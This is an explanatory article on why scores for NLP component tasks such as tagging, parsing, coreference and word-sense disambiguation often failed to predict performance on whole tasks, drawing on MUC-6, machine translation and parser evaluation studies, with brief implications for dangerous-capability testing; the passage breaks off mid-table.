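# Why component tasks stopped tracking progress in language understanding, and what that implies for dangerous-capability tests

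## Component tasks and what their scores were meant to show

Natural language processing is the field that builds computer programs to analyse, translate and produce human language. For decades, its researchers usually divided understanding a text into smaller jobs, such as finding names, working out the grammar of a sentence or settling what a pronoun refers to, and wrote and tested a separate program for each. Each job, defined and scored on its own, is a component task. Component tasks are supposed to contribute to a whole task that people care about, such as answering questions about a document.

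*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) explains that computer scientists settled for "reduced objectives", each capturing one aspect of a text's meaning, because nobody had agreed on what a complete computer representation of that meaning would look like. These component tasks also had practical advantages. People could mark up a collection of texts by hand with the correct answers for one component to create a benchmark, a fixed test on which any laboratory could compare its program with everyone else's. A good program for one component could also be used in many larger systems.

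### One sentence in a pipeline

The larger system was usually a pipeline, a chain of separate programs, each working on the previous one's output. The table shows one short sentence passing through a pipeline.

| Program | What it adds to "Maria sold her car because it leaked." |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits the text into eight units: seven words and a full stop |
| Part-of-speech tagger | *Maria* is a proper noun, *sold* a past-tense verb, *her* a possessive pronoun, *car* a noun, *because* a conjunction, *it* a pronoun, *leaked* a past-tense verb |
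| Parser | *Maria* is the subject of *sold* and *her car* is its object; *because it leaked* depends on *sold*; *it* is the subject of *leaked* |
| Semantic role labeller | In the selling, *Maria* is the seller, *her car* the thing sold and *because it leaked* the reason; in the leaking, *it* is the thing that leaked |
| Coreference resolver | *her* refers to *Maria*; *it* refers to *her car* |

Only after the last step does the computer hold the fact that Maria's car leaked, which the sentence never states in those words.

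Role labelling, the least familiar of these tasks, records who did what to whom regardless of wording. *Semantic Role Labeling* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023) gives the example of a company buying stock. A writer can describe this with "bought", "sold to" or the noun "purchase". The company's grammatical position changes each time, but it is always the buyer. A program that has the roles can answer "who bought the stock?" whichever wording the writer uses.

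Role labelling depends on parsing, parsing on tagging, and tagging on tokenizing (Resnik and Lin, 2010, *Evaluation of NLP Systems*), so an early mistake causes errors in later steps. For example, the word "her" can be a possessive, as in "her car", or an object, as in "I sold her a car". If the tagger marks it as an object in "Maria sold her car", the next three programs produce errors even though they process their input properly. The parser finds two objects after "sold", the role labeller makes "her" the buyer, and the coreference resolver searches for a woman other than Maria, because English would use "herself" if Maria were the buyer.

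Pipelines like this were in everyday use. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes one that began in 2006 as an internal replacement for programs that the Stanford group had joined with custom code. Stanford released CoreNLP free in 2010, and researchers, companies and governments used it. It ran from tokenizing to coreference, and each program added its results to a shared record of the text. Between tagging and parsing came named entity recognition, the component task of finding names and labelling them as people, places or organisations.

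### From pipelines to end-to-end models

Linguists wrote the rules for the earliest programs by hand. By 1997, Resnik and Lin recount, hand-labelled texts had transformed tagging and parsing, because programs could now learn statistical patterns from the labels. The programs still formed a chain, because researchers chose which clues each one used, and many of those clues came from other programs. For example, the best role labeller that Collobert and colleagues could find used the output of two different parsers.

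In 2011 Collobert and colleagues tried to do without most of this. They fed nearly raw words into a neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable numbers, and training determined what each layer computed. Much of what the network learned came from about 852 million words of unlabelled text. It came close to the best specialised programs on most of the four component tasks they tried, including role labelling. This approach removed the chain underneath each component task, but the tasks themselves were still the old ones.

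Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025) date the later milestones in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*. Word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words and that a program learns from plain text, came in 2013. Pretrained models such as Google's BERT came in 2018 and 2019. Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words, largely by hiding words and having the model fill them in, before anyone adapted it to a particular job. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) wrote in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that such models seemed "poised to displace" pipelines. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a user could type a request for the whole task.

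Developers train a system of this last kind, called an end-to-end model, to go from input to final output without separately built intermediate steps. Opitz and colleagues observe that large language models write fluent text with no module designed to capture grammar. The organization of a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), reflects the change. In its August 2026 release, large language models fill the first volume, and tagging, parsing, role labelling and coreference are in the third.

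### How to score a component

An intrinsic evaluation scores a component against an answer key for its own task, while an extrinsic evaluation measures how well a larger application works when it uses that component. Resnik and Lin illustrate the difference with a search engine that contains a program for extracting facts from sentences. The intrinsic test compares the extracted facts with a list that people have drawn up. The extrinsic test runs the search engine with and without the program, or with a rival program in its place, and counts correct answers to users' questions. The two scores can improve by different amounts. Suppose a new version of the program gets 90 facts out of 100 right, up from 80, but the search engine's correct answers rise only from 60 out of 100 to 61.

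Extrinsic tests are slow and expensive, and academic labs often can't run them, so researchers commonly used intrinsic scores instead. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) described finding intrinsic tests that correlate with extrinsic ones as an open problem.

Most intrinsic scores rest on two fractions. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the program found. Suppose a news story mentions ten people and a name-finder marks eight strings of words as people, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Either number is easy to push up alone. A program that marks only the one name it is surest of will probably have perfect precision, and one that marks every string in the story has perfect recall. For this reason researchers usually report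 F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the name-finder, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, so precision of 100% with recall of 10% gives an F1 of 18%, where an ordinary average would give 55%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which does not suit every use. Resnik and Lin note that a lawyer searching for precedents cares more about recall, because a single missed ruling can undermine an argument.

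The component tasks differed in difficulty. Among the benchmark systems that Collobert and colleagues set out to match in 2011, the tagger labelled 97.2% of words correctly, the name-finder had an F1 of 89.3%, and the role labeller had an F1 of 77.9%.

Rank correlation measures whether two tests put systems in the same order. The common version, Spearman's, runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed orders. When there are no ties the formula is

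ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Take five parsers that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on an intrinsic test. If a question-answering system that uses them ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If it ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the sum is 26 and ρ is −0.3, so choosing a parser by its intrinsic score would have been slightly worse than drawing lots. Small samples call for some care here. With only five systems, a purely random order reaches 0.8 or more one time in fifteen.

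### Three uses of a component score

Developers use component scores to diagnose a system. Hirschman and Thompson's *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing* describes diagnostic evaluation as a profile of where a system does well and badly across the kinds of input it may meet. It adds that developers can also use this evaluation to check that a change had the intended effect and no other. Diagnosis can be quite exact in a pipeline. A researcher can give the parser human-corrected tags, then gradually add errors and measure how quickly the parses get worse. This requires no theory of language understanding, because the parser is a program inside the system that someone can repair if it is at fault.

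Researchers and their funders also read component scores as a measure of progress towards the whole task. The organisers of the 1995 information-extraction tests scored several components separately alongside the full job. Hirschman and Thompson credit regular common tests with rapid technical progress, citing speech recognition, where the rate of wrong words had halved every two years for six years. Speech recognition is an easier case than most because its users want the words themselves, so fewer wrong words is progress. Few people outside linguistics want a parse tree for its own sake, so a better parsing score matters to everyone else only if something they do want improves with it. Collobert and colleagues doubted that this would reliably happen, writing that gains from tuning a system to one benchmark "teach us little about the means to progress" towards understanding.

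A component score can also serve as a warning or reassurance about an ability that nobody has yet seen the system show. A high score suggests that the full ability is close, and a low score suggests that it is far off. AI developers and government institutes now test dangerous capabilities in parts, such as the separate stages of a cyberattack, often because testing the whole capability would be unsafe or impractical. Developers then use the scores to help decide which safeguards a model needs.

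### Four assumptions

Using a component score to measure progress or give warning means inferring something about the whole task from one part of it. The most basic assumption behind this inference is that the whole task requires the component. This was true by construction in the pipeline that handled Maria's car, because the role labeller could not run without a parse. But it need not be true of other ways of getting from a text to an answer. If a language model can identify what leaked without being able to produce a parse tree, we can't infer its ability to answer questions from its low parsing score.

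There is evidence that BERT does something like parsing internally, but component tests also assumed that a system performs the component in the form tested. Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and trained small classifiers to predict linguistic labels from the numbers in its successive layers. Parts of speech became recoverable in the lowest layers, then grammatical structure, then semantic roles, then coreference, which is the order of the old pipeline. Individual sentences often departed from that order. In the sports sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "smoked" means "beat soundly". From the lower layers, the classifiers labelled Toronto a place. Once its role as the thing being smoked had become clear, the label changed to an organisation, the team. CoreNLP could not use the parse to revise a label in this way, because its name-finder ran before its parser. So a model may contain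 something like the component and still use it in a way that the standalone test was not designed to measure. Tenney and colleagues caution that their method cannot show how the model uses a pattern found in its layers, or that a pattern not found is absent.

Estimating a whole system's performance from its component scores also requires a rule for combining them. Multiplying the scores works if the components' errors are independent and any error spoils the result. Under those conditions, a chain of four programs that each handle 95% of sentences correctly gets 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of sentences right. Resnik and Lin confirm that some systems behave like this, producing poor final output from components that each look good. They also describe search engines that take a query in one language and find documents in another. These worked about as well as search within a single language, even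 though their translation was little better than word for word, which was poor by human standards. Queries and documents contain several words for the same idea, so a few bad translations did little harm. Multiplying the component scores would have badly underestimated these systems.

A component test can warn of a dangerous ability only if systems also master the component before the whole. Pipeline builders could count on this order because they needed a working parser before they could build a role labeller on top of it. An end-to-end model learns its abilities from the same training, which does not fix the order in which they appear. If the whole ability appears first, a low score on the component reassures people when they should be worried. The component must also appear early enough to leave time to act. A developer who tests each new model once gets no advance warning if the component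 and the whole ability first appear in the same model.

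## The 1995 Message Understanding Conference

At the sixth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-6) in 1995, a US government programme scored the same language systems on several component tasks and on a whole task, so the results show how closely the two kinds of score were related. The whole task, information extraction, meant reading news articles and filling in a database record for each event of a given kind. Ralph Grishman of New York University chaired the planning committee. Beth Sundheim ran the tests at a US Navy laboratory, with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

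Teams had to enter the tests to attend the conference. Each team received sample texts and instructions, built a system, and ran it unchanged on unseen articles. The organisers scored the output against records people had filled in by hand.

### Why the planners divided the task

The records had grown with each conference. In *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, Grishman and Sundheim count 10 slots to fill in 1989, when the texts were navy messages about sightings and engagements, and 24 in 1992, when they were reports of terrorist attacks. For MUC-5 in 1993, the record for an international joint venture had 47 slots, and the instructions ran to more than 40 pages. One article reported that Bridgestone Sports would make golf clubs in Taiwan with two partners. A system had to name the partners, give golf clubs their two-digit code in the US industrial classification, and work out that if two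 shares were 75% and 15%, the partner with "the remainder" owned 10%.

Most teams worked on the MUC-5 tasks for six months, and the best result was 57% recall and 64% precision. Grishman and Sundheim doubted that many customers could justify so much work for one kind of event. Much of the work had gone into details specific to the two subjects, joint ventures and microchip manufacturing. The scores didn't show whether the underlying technology was improving.

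In December 1993 DARPA brought researchers and officials together to set goals for the next round. They wanted components useful straight away, systems that developers could move to a new subject within weeks, and more work on "deeper understanding". The committee drew up six tests, and each team could choose which to enter. The examples below all use a *Wall Street Journal* article about a change of leadership at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson.

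| Test | What a system had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Mark names, dates and sums of money | *Martin Puris* is a person, *Ammirati & Puris* an organisation |
| Template elements | Gather the basic facts about each person or organisation into one record | Coca-Cola: also called Coke, a company, based in Atlanta, United States |
| Scenario templates | Fill in a record for each event of the chosen kind | Peter Kim joins McCann as vice chairman from J. Walter Thompson |
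| Coreference | Link expressions that refer to the same thing | In "Mr. James says he framed it", *he* is Mr. James |
| Word senses | Choose each word's meaning from a dictionary | In "talent agency", *agency* is a business, not a government office |
| Predicate-argument structure | Draw a tree of the grammatical relations in a sentence | In "McCann has initiated a new system", *McCann* is the subject and *system* the object |

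### The committee's warning

The first three tests measured output that somebody might want for its own sake, while the last three measured steps inside a system. The committee added these last three, with strong encouragement from DARPA, because teams were increasingly relying on matching local patterns of words and doing too little work on methods for deeper analysis.

The committee knew this was a gamble. It assumed that a program should go through certain steps to understand a document, and Grishman and Sundheim acknowledge that not everyone agreed. If language technology developed in quite different ways, the internal evaluations "might turn out to be irrelevant distractions". The committee went ahead because most members considered these steps fairly basic to understanding and thought that testing them would encourage progress. A team that disagreed could skip those evaluations.

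The committee had called three abilities basic to understanding, but after a trial it kept the internal test for only one. In spring 1994 volunteers marked up a short newspaper article by hand for each test. For word senses they used WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and found some of its distinctions too fine to apply consistently. For predicate-argument structure, almost every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases raised a new question that the group had to settle together. Coreference also caused problems, but they looked the easiest to solve, and the committee was convinced that extraction depended on coreference. In June 1994 it kept that test and dropped the other two, which covered abilities that the working systems of the day made little use of. Most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures, and word senses mattered little to programs that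 worked on one narrow subject at a time.

### The results

The organisers kept the event type secret until the beginning of September 1995, when they announced that it would be changes in companies' senior management. Teams then had four weeks to adapt their systems. Sixteen teams took part. Fifteen entered the named-entity test, eleven the template-element test, nine the scenario-template test and seven the coreference test. The test set was 100 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the named-entity and coreference tests used 30 of them.

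The table gives the best system's scores from Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*. The last column shows how well two people agreed when the organisers scored one person's answers against the other's.

| Test | Recall | Precision | F1 | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 96% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Template elements | 75% | 86% | 80% | 93% |
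| Coreference | 59% | 72% | 65% | 81% |
| Scenario templates | 47% | 70% | 56% | 83% |

The best system at identifying names came within 0.3 points of the human score. Half of the 20 systems scored above 90%, more than the organisers had expected. Coreference scores were much lower, with five of the seven systems achieving 51% to 63% recall and 62% to 72% precision. The best system on the full task found less than half of the required information.

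### Why finding the names was not enough

The McCann article reports that Peter Kim "was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson" as vice chairman. That sentence contains three names, and none of them is Kim's new employer. A reader knows that he went to McCann because the previous sentence was about McCann. A program could mark every name in the sentence correctly and still fail to identify Kim's new employer. Only two systems produced a record recognisable as this event, and the better one listed Kim as vice chairman of WPP Group, which owned the firm he had left. Systems commonly failed to treat "hired" as a sign of a management change.

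Records of people and organisations held only about a quarter of the information that the scenario test required. The rest concerned the event itself, where error rates, which count wrong, missing and superfluous entries, were high. The easiest slot recorded whether a person was entering or leaving a post, and even the best system had an error rate of 47% on it. The lowest error rate was 70% on the slot for the organisation that a manager had come from or was going to. Systems were much better at identifying which articles reported management changes. One found 98% of them, with precision above 80%.

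Some of the shortfall came from the design of the test. Sundheim notes that three of the slots often required inferring details, such as whether a new manager had started work yet, from subtle hints, and that the human annotators had trouble with two of the three. She reports a proposal to drop these slots and focus on the core of each event.

The high named-entity score also depended on easy cases. Most names can be recognized by their form or by the words next to them, and capital letters help a great deal. When SRA, the company with the best name-finder, ran it on an all-capitals version of the articles, its F1 dropped by nearly 10 points. Other names require more of the context. In the template-element test, six of the eleven teams' systems recorded the company J. Walter Thompson as a person. Such cases were too rare to affect the named-entity average much, but the scenario test was full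 of problems that local clues could not settle.

The name scores were a poor guide even to which team would do best on the whole task. New York University had the top scenario score but came seventh of the nine scenario teams on names. SRA came first on names and third on scenarios. Spearman's rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.5 across the nine teams, but roughly zero without the two weakest, which came eighth and ninth on both. Seven teams is a very small sample, and many of the differences between their scenario scores were not statistically significant. All seven also scored above 88% on names, so their name scores varied too little to explain much of the difference in their scenario scores.

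### Which component was at fault?

The scenario scores were also close together. In *Message Understanding Conference-6*, Grishman and Sundheim suspected that most teams had solved the same "easy" problems and got stuck on the same "hard" ones, but they could not say what the hard ones were. They wondered whether systems had too few patterns, lacked background knowledge about business, or failed at coreference. They hoped to find a single problem that everyone could work on, but thought it more likely that systems were failing in many areas.

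The component scores could not settle this, partly because two of the possible causes, patterns and background knowledge, had no test of their own. Coreference had a test, but only six of the nine scenario teams entered it. Its answer key did not distinguish pronouns from names or descriptions, which made detailed analysis difficult. The test also overlapped with the named-entity test. Some teams estimated that matching names with their short forms alone would give about 30% recall on coreference, so a middling score could come largely from being good at finding names.

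The systems' design made errors even harder to trace. Hobbs's *The Generic Information Extraction System* describes such a system as a series of modules that "at each step add structure and often lose information, hopefully irrelevant". Any of these modules could have caused an empty slot in the final record. The organisers did not test how much the final records would improve if systems were given human-corrected input, such as a perfect set of coreference links.

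On the McCann article, systems handled pronouns and names fairly well but had difficulty with descriptions such as "the big Hollywood talent agency". The template-element test also suggested that descriptions were a problem, as the top system found only 38% of the descriptions of organisations. But neither result showed how many scenario errors would disappear if systems handled descriptions correctly.

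The scenario results also gave some support to the committee's doubts about its internal tests. At the previous five conferences, New York University's system had started by fully parsing each sentence. Grishman explains in *The NYU System for MUC-6 or Where's the Syntax?* that this had put his team at a disadvantage against groups that matched local patterns, partly because it was slow. For MUC-6 the team switched to patterns and came first. Sheffield, Manitoba and Durham, which Sundheim lists among the teams still parsing whole sentences, came sixth, seventh and ninth. The teams differed in too many other ways for this to prove that full parsing was a handicap, but NYU's result shows that a team could come first without it.

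### What the tests achieved

The named-entity test met its goal. By the time Grishman and Sundheim wrote up the results, companies had turned a couple of the systems into commercial products, and developers were building several into government text-processing systems. Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating the test on the same terms. It helped that finding names is useful in itself. For someone who wants to index the people and companies in a newspaper, the score roughly measures how well a system would do the work, provided the newspaper resembles the *Wall Street Journal*.

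The conference also showed that teams could build extraction systems much faster. The best system had an F1 of 56% after four weeks' work, while the best scores on the four MUC-5 tasks ranged from 49% to 60% after six months or more. Sundheim cautions that nobody had measured how difficult the new task was compared with the old ones. But teams generally agreed that already having code for people and organisations made it easier to adapt to a new kind of event. Work on a component did help with the whole task, by shortening the time needed to roughly match the earlier scores.

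Work on coreference produced less in 1995 because much of the effort went into defining it. Over a tenth of the links in the answer key were optional, because either the text was ambiguous or the definition was still unsettled. Grishman and Sundheim hoped the hand-marked articles would encourage more research.

Hobbs and Riloff, in *Information Extraction*, credit the conferences with prompting much of the field's technology. Performance on the whole task improved more slowly. Ralph Weischedel, who had sat on the MUC-6 committee, and Boschee wrote in *What Can Be Accomplished with the State of the Art* (2018) that extraction scores "remain low", although they also described applications in which the systems had proved useful.

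### Word senses in machine translation

Word-sense disambiguation, one of the two components the committee dropped, had its own series of tests, Senseval, on which accuracy rose steadily. Many researchers assumed that machine translation would eventually need such a component, since a word with two meanings often has two translations.

Marine Carpuat and Dekai Wu, computer scientists in Hong Kong, tested this in *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation* (2005). They added the program that had won the Chinese section of the third Senseval by a large margin to a system that translated Chinese into English. The system had learned possible translations from about a million pairs of sentences, and it chose between them mostly with a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of English words is. Carpuat and Wu tried restricting the system to English words that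 fitted the predicted sense, and also tried swapping the predicted word into the finished translation.

Neither method produced the expected gain in BLEU, an automatic score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with translations by people. On a scale of 0 to 100, the system scored 13.1 alone and between 12.3 and 12.5 with the added component. The test had only 175 sentences, so the drop may not mean much.

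*Evaluating the Word Sense Disambiguation Performance of Statistical Machine Translation* (Carpuat and Wu, 2005) compared the dedicated component with the translation system on the Senseval test. The component chose the right sense 66.2% of the time, and the translation system at most 33.0%, even after Carpuat and Wu had adapted it to the test.

One example shows how a better choice of word could produce a worse translation. The sense program sometimes correctly chose "impact" where the translation system would have used "shock". But the language model gave little weight to phrases containing "impact", so the system could not build a good sentence around it. It produced "against Japan for peace constitution impact", which scored lower than the version with "shocks". BLEU gives fluent phrases higher scores and can undervalue a correct word, but a variant that counted only single words gave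 largely similar results.

Two years later the same researchers got the gain they had been looking for, after changing what counted as a sense. *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation* (Carpuat and Wu, 2007) describes a system in which the "senses" of a Chinese phrase are the English translations that the translation system is already considering, even though a dictionary might treat two of these as synonyms. The new component covered phrases of several words as well as single words, and it learned from the same bilingual text as the rest of the system. It improved translation on all four test sets by all eight measures. On the largest set, 1,788 sentences of news, BLEU rose from 20.4 to 20.9, a small but statistically significant gain. In a test set of travellers' phrases, "Please turn to the Central Line" became "Please transfer to Central Line".

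The 2007 translation system was also a newer type that worked with phrases, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the new senses. An experiment in *How Phrase Sense Disambiguation outperforms Word Sense Disambiguation for Statistical Machine Translation* (Carpuat and Wu, 2007) comes closer to doing so. It kept the newer system but limited the sense predictions to single words. BLEU fell slightly on all three sets of travellers' phrases, and results on other measures were mixed. With predictions for whole phrases, every measure improved on every set. Carpuat and Wu acknowledge that another group had raised its BLEU score using only single words and two-word phrases, though that group tested one task and reported no other measure.

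The component became useful once it made the same choices the translation system had to make. By then it was no longer doing the task that Senseval had scored with dictionary senses, and Carpuat and Wu evaluated it only by the quality of the translations.

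## Parsing scores and the applications that used parsers

Unlike Carpuat and Wu's translation system, which could run without a word-sense component, many applications needed a parser because their designers had built them to take grammatical relations as input. In 2018, researchers ran three such applications on the output of 17 parsers, which let them compare parsing scores directly with usefulness.

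### Scoring a parse

A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the link with a grammatical relation. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root of the sentence. The table shows the correct parse of "Maria did not sell the car" and two parses with one mistake each.

| Word | Correct head and relation | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|---|
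| Maria | *sell*, subject | correct | correct |
| did | *sell*, auxiliary verb | correct | correct |
| not | *sell*, negation | **head is *did*** | correct |
| sell | none (root) | correct | correct |
| the | *car*, article | correct | **head is *sell*** |
| car | *sell*, object | correct | correct |

The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words to which a parser assigns both the right head and the right label. Parsers A and B each get five words out of six, or 83%. An unlabelled score counts only the heads, so a parser that linked "car" to "sell" but called it the subject would lose a point on LAS but not on the unlabelled score. When parsers also have to split the text into words, researchers compute LAS as an F1 score, because a parser's words may not match those in the answer key.

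LAS counts these two mistakes equally, but they could affect an application very differently. For example, a program might decide which words "not" applies to partly by counting the links between each word and "not". In the correct tree, "Maria" is two links away, through "sell". Parser A's mistake increases that distance to three and changes the distance for every other word too, while Parser B's changes only the distance to "the".

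### Seventeen parsers in three applications

*The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) reports results for sixteen teams and a baseline parser. The teams parsed about 850,000 words and punctuation marks of English text, and the organisers fed the parses to the three applications. The organisers retrained and tuned each application for each parser, so that no parser would score worse merely because an application was better suited to another parser's output.

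The results of an earlier round in 2017 had been hard to interpret because the teams used different grammatical schemes and very different amounts of training text. In 2018 every parser followed the same scheme, Universal Dependencies, and the rules limited training data to that scheme's English treebanks, which are collections of sentences with correct parses. Together these treebanks contained around 200,000 words.

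| Application | What it had to find |
|---|---|
| Biological event extraction | Events in biomedical texts, such as one protein activating another, with their participants |
| Negation | The exact words that a given "not" or "by no means" applies to in Conan Doyle's stories, and the event it negates |
| Opinion analysis | Who holds the opinion behind a given expression such as "praise" or "horrible" |

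The negation program used link distances like those in the example above. The organisers scored each application by F1 and averaged the three results. The winning parser, UDPipe-Future, averaged 56.2, and the last team averaged 53.5. UDPipe-Future did not come first in any single application. The parsers differed far more in LAS, which ranged from 60.5 to 84.7 among those with a LAS score.

Those parsing scores came from a larger competition whose deadline was two weeks earlier. The organisers asked the teams what they had changed between the two deadlines. The correlations cover eight teams and the baseline, because the organisers left out the four teams that did not reply and four whose two entries were not comparable.

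Across these nine systems, a parser's average rank in the applications correlated fairly strongly with its accuracy on coarse parts of speech such as noun and verb (Spearman 0.88) and with its LAS (0.67). The first correlation is a little odd, because most of the parsers' results did not depend on the coarse tags. The negation program, for example, always did better with finer tags when a parser supplied them. Accurate coarse tags may just have been a sign of a well-made parser.

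The average hides large differences between the applications. LAS had a correlation of 0.75 with results on opinions but only 0.05 with results on negation. Of the nine systems, the one with the highest LAS tied for sixth on negation, and the one with the lowest came third. Parsers that did well on events also tended to do badly on negation, with a correlation of −0.41, so no single parsing score could have predicted both well.

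Some of this disagreement probably comes from information that two of the parsers left out. Uppsala University's parser came first on opinions and near the top on events, but last on negation. It produced no fine-grained tags or real dictionary forms, both of which the negation program used. Fares and colleagues suspect that the missing tags hurt it. *82 Treebanks, 34 Models* (Smith, Bohnet and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team had no time to work on dictionary forms and filled that column with the words themselves in lower case. IBM's parser, the only other one of the nine without fine-grained tags, came second to last on negation. But leaving both out does not make LAS a good predictor of negation scores, since the correlation across the other seven is about −0.2.

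Nine systems are too few to establish much. The rough 95% range is 0.50 to 0.98 for coarse tagging's correlation of 0.88 and 0 to 0.93 for LAS's 0.67, so coarse tagging may not have been a better guide than LAS. For negation the range is −0.65 to 0.70, so the relation could be strong in either direction. Fares and colleagues also compared nine parsing measures with four application results, and with so few systems, some of those 36 correlations will be high by chance.

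### ArmParser and UniMelb

Two of the parsers outside the nine had application results very different from their parsing scores. One of them, ArmParser, had an LAS of 60.5, the lowest of any parser with a score, and came last on opinions but tied for first place on negation. The organisers looked at its output and found that it had split the 1,089 test sentences into more than 2,000 fragments. Their scoring program then cut the correct answers to fit the fragments, which made them shorter and easier to match. This extrinsic score was misleading, so a test on a real application can go wrong too. The fault came to light because the result was so implausible.

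The University of Melbourne's entry, UniMelb, ranked tenth on LAS but did best in the applications, with an average of 59.1. Its lead over the official winner was larger than the winner's lead over the last team. UniMelb's largest lead was on biological events, where it scored 53.6 and the next parser scored 49.8. Nguyen and Verspoor (2018) explain in *An improved neural network model for joint POS tagging and dependency parsing* that they had not known about the limit on training data. They had trained the parser on *Wall Street Journal* articles and on GENIA, a treebank of biomedical text, so the organisers left it out of the official ranking.

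UniMelb's middling LAS belonged to a different model, which the team had trained on the permitted treebanks for the parsing competition, so this case doesn't show that a mediocre parser can be the most useful one. It shows that a parsing score measures one trained model on one kind of text, and that more suitable training text can matter more to an application than the differences between competing parsers.

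Nguyen and Verspoor argue that better parsing doesn't always mean better applications, citing the winner of the 2017 round. Its parser design was about one point more accurate than theirs on newspaper text, and it had more training data. Yet with the same grammatical scheme as their entry, UniMelb, it scored lower on events (50.3 against 53.6) and opinions (63.7 against 64.7), though much higher on negation (65.1 against 59.0). Nguyen and Verspoor treat the two years' results as directly comparable, but Fares and colleagues do not, because they had since improved the event program and fixed a fault that leaked correct answers into the negation results. Only the opinion program had stayed the same, and the two opinion scores differ by one point.

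As long as applications took parses as input, a parser's score was informative about their performance, but how informative depended on the application. Fares and colleagues conclude that even many parsing measures together could not fully determine which parser would serve an application best.

### Teaching a pretrained model to parse

Pretrained models such as BERT made parsers optional because they can judge whether one sentence follows from another without producing a parse. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which full dependency parsing was still difficult for large language models. Researchers could now ask whether adding a parser's syntactic information to such a model improved its performance.

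In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) added syntactic knowledge through training. They first used an English treebank to teach parsing to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about ten times as much text. Both parsed well, with an LAS of about 90%. Glavaš and Vulić then trained them on language understanding tasks and compared them with copies that had not been taught to parse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

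| Task | BERT | BERT after parsing | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| The same, with misleading grammar | 53.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Questions about social situations | 60.7 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

Three of the eight results rose and five fell. The largest gain was BERT's 3.4 points on the second task, which uses sentences that mislead a model relying on shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyers laughed" contains the words "the lawyers laughed" but does not mean that they did. Grammar should help most on this task, but RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on it. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned the grammar BERT was missing from its larger body of training text.

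Learning to parse might also have overwritten something useful. To check this, Glavaš and Vulić froze the original network and stored the parsing knowledge in small added layers. That produced no significant gains either.

Glavaš and Vulić did see gains when they moved a task between languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to parse Turkish or Chinese, then trained it on a task in English and tested it on the same task in the other language. On a test of choosing the likelier cause or result of an event, the parsing training raised accuracy from 52.0% to 57.4% in Turkish and from 61.2% to 65.4% in Chinese. But it also exposed the model to more Turkish and Chinese text. When they instead trained the model to fill in hidden words in the same sentences, without the parses, it reached 56.4% in Turkish and 63.2% in Chinese. This suggests that the extra text accounted for most of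 the gain in Turkish and about half of it in Chinese.

### Giving a pretrained model the parse itself

A model that doesn't benefit from being trained to parse might still benefit from being given a parse. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, gave BERT a dependency tree for each sentence, using an added network that passed information along the tree's links. They tried trees from three sources, and the table shows the results on semantic role labelling in *Wall Street Journal* text.

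| Source of the tree | Words with the right head | Role labelling F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No tree | – | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | 100% | 91.0 |

Human-made trees raised the role labelling score by 3.5 points, but trees from a good parser did not raise it. Results on a second benchmark followed the same pattern. Raising the parser's score from 84% to 93% brought none of the benefit, although someone choosing a parser by its score would have expected that step to bring much of it. Sachan and colleagues suggest that automatic trees mostly repeat what BERT has already learned, and that the remaining parsing errors lead the model to ignore the trees.

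The gain from human-made trees persisted in larger models, with the large version of RoBERTa rising from 89.5 to 91.5 on role labelling. But role labelling is itself a component task, and an unusually favourable one. Its answers are phrases from the grammatical analysis, so a perfect tree probably shows where many of them begin and end. Even human-made trees did not improve name finding. On identifying the relation between two people or organisations, for which only automatic trees were available, the better of the two methods gained 0.3 points and the other lost 4.5. In ordinary use, nobody parses the text by hand before a system reads it.

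### Results in favour of parsing

Other researchers did get gains from automatic parses. In *Syntax-BERT*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) divided a model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, into dozens of channels. Each channel connected only words with a particular relation in the parse tree, such as a word and its head, or two words three links apart. The model learned which channels to rely on for each task. Bai and colleagues tested this on GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tests, using trees mostly from an automatic parser.

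| Model | GLUE average | With parse trees |
|---|---|---|
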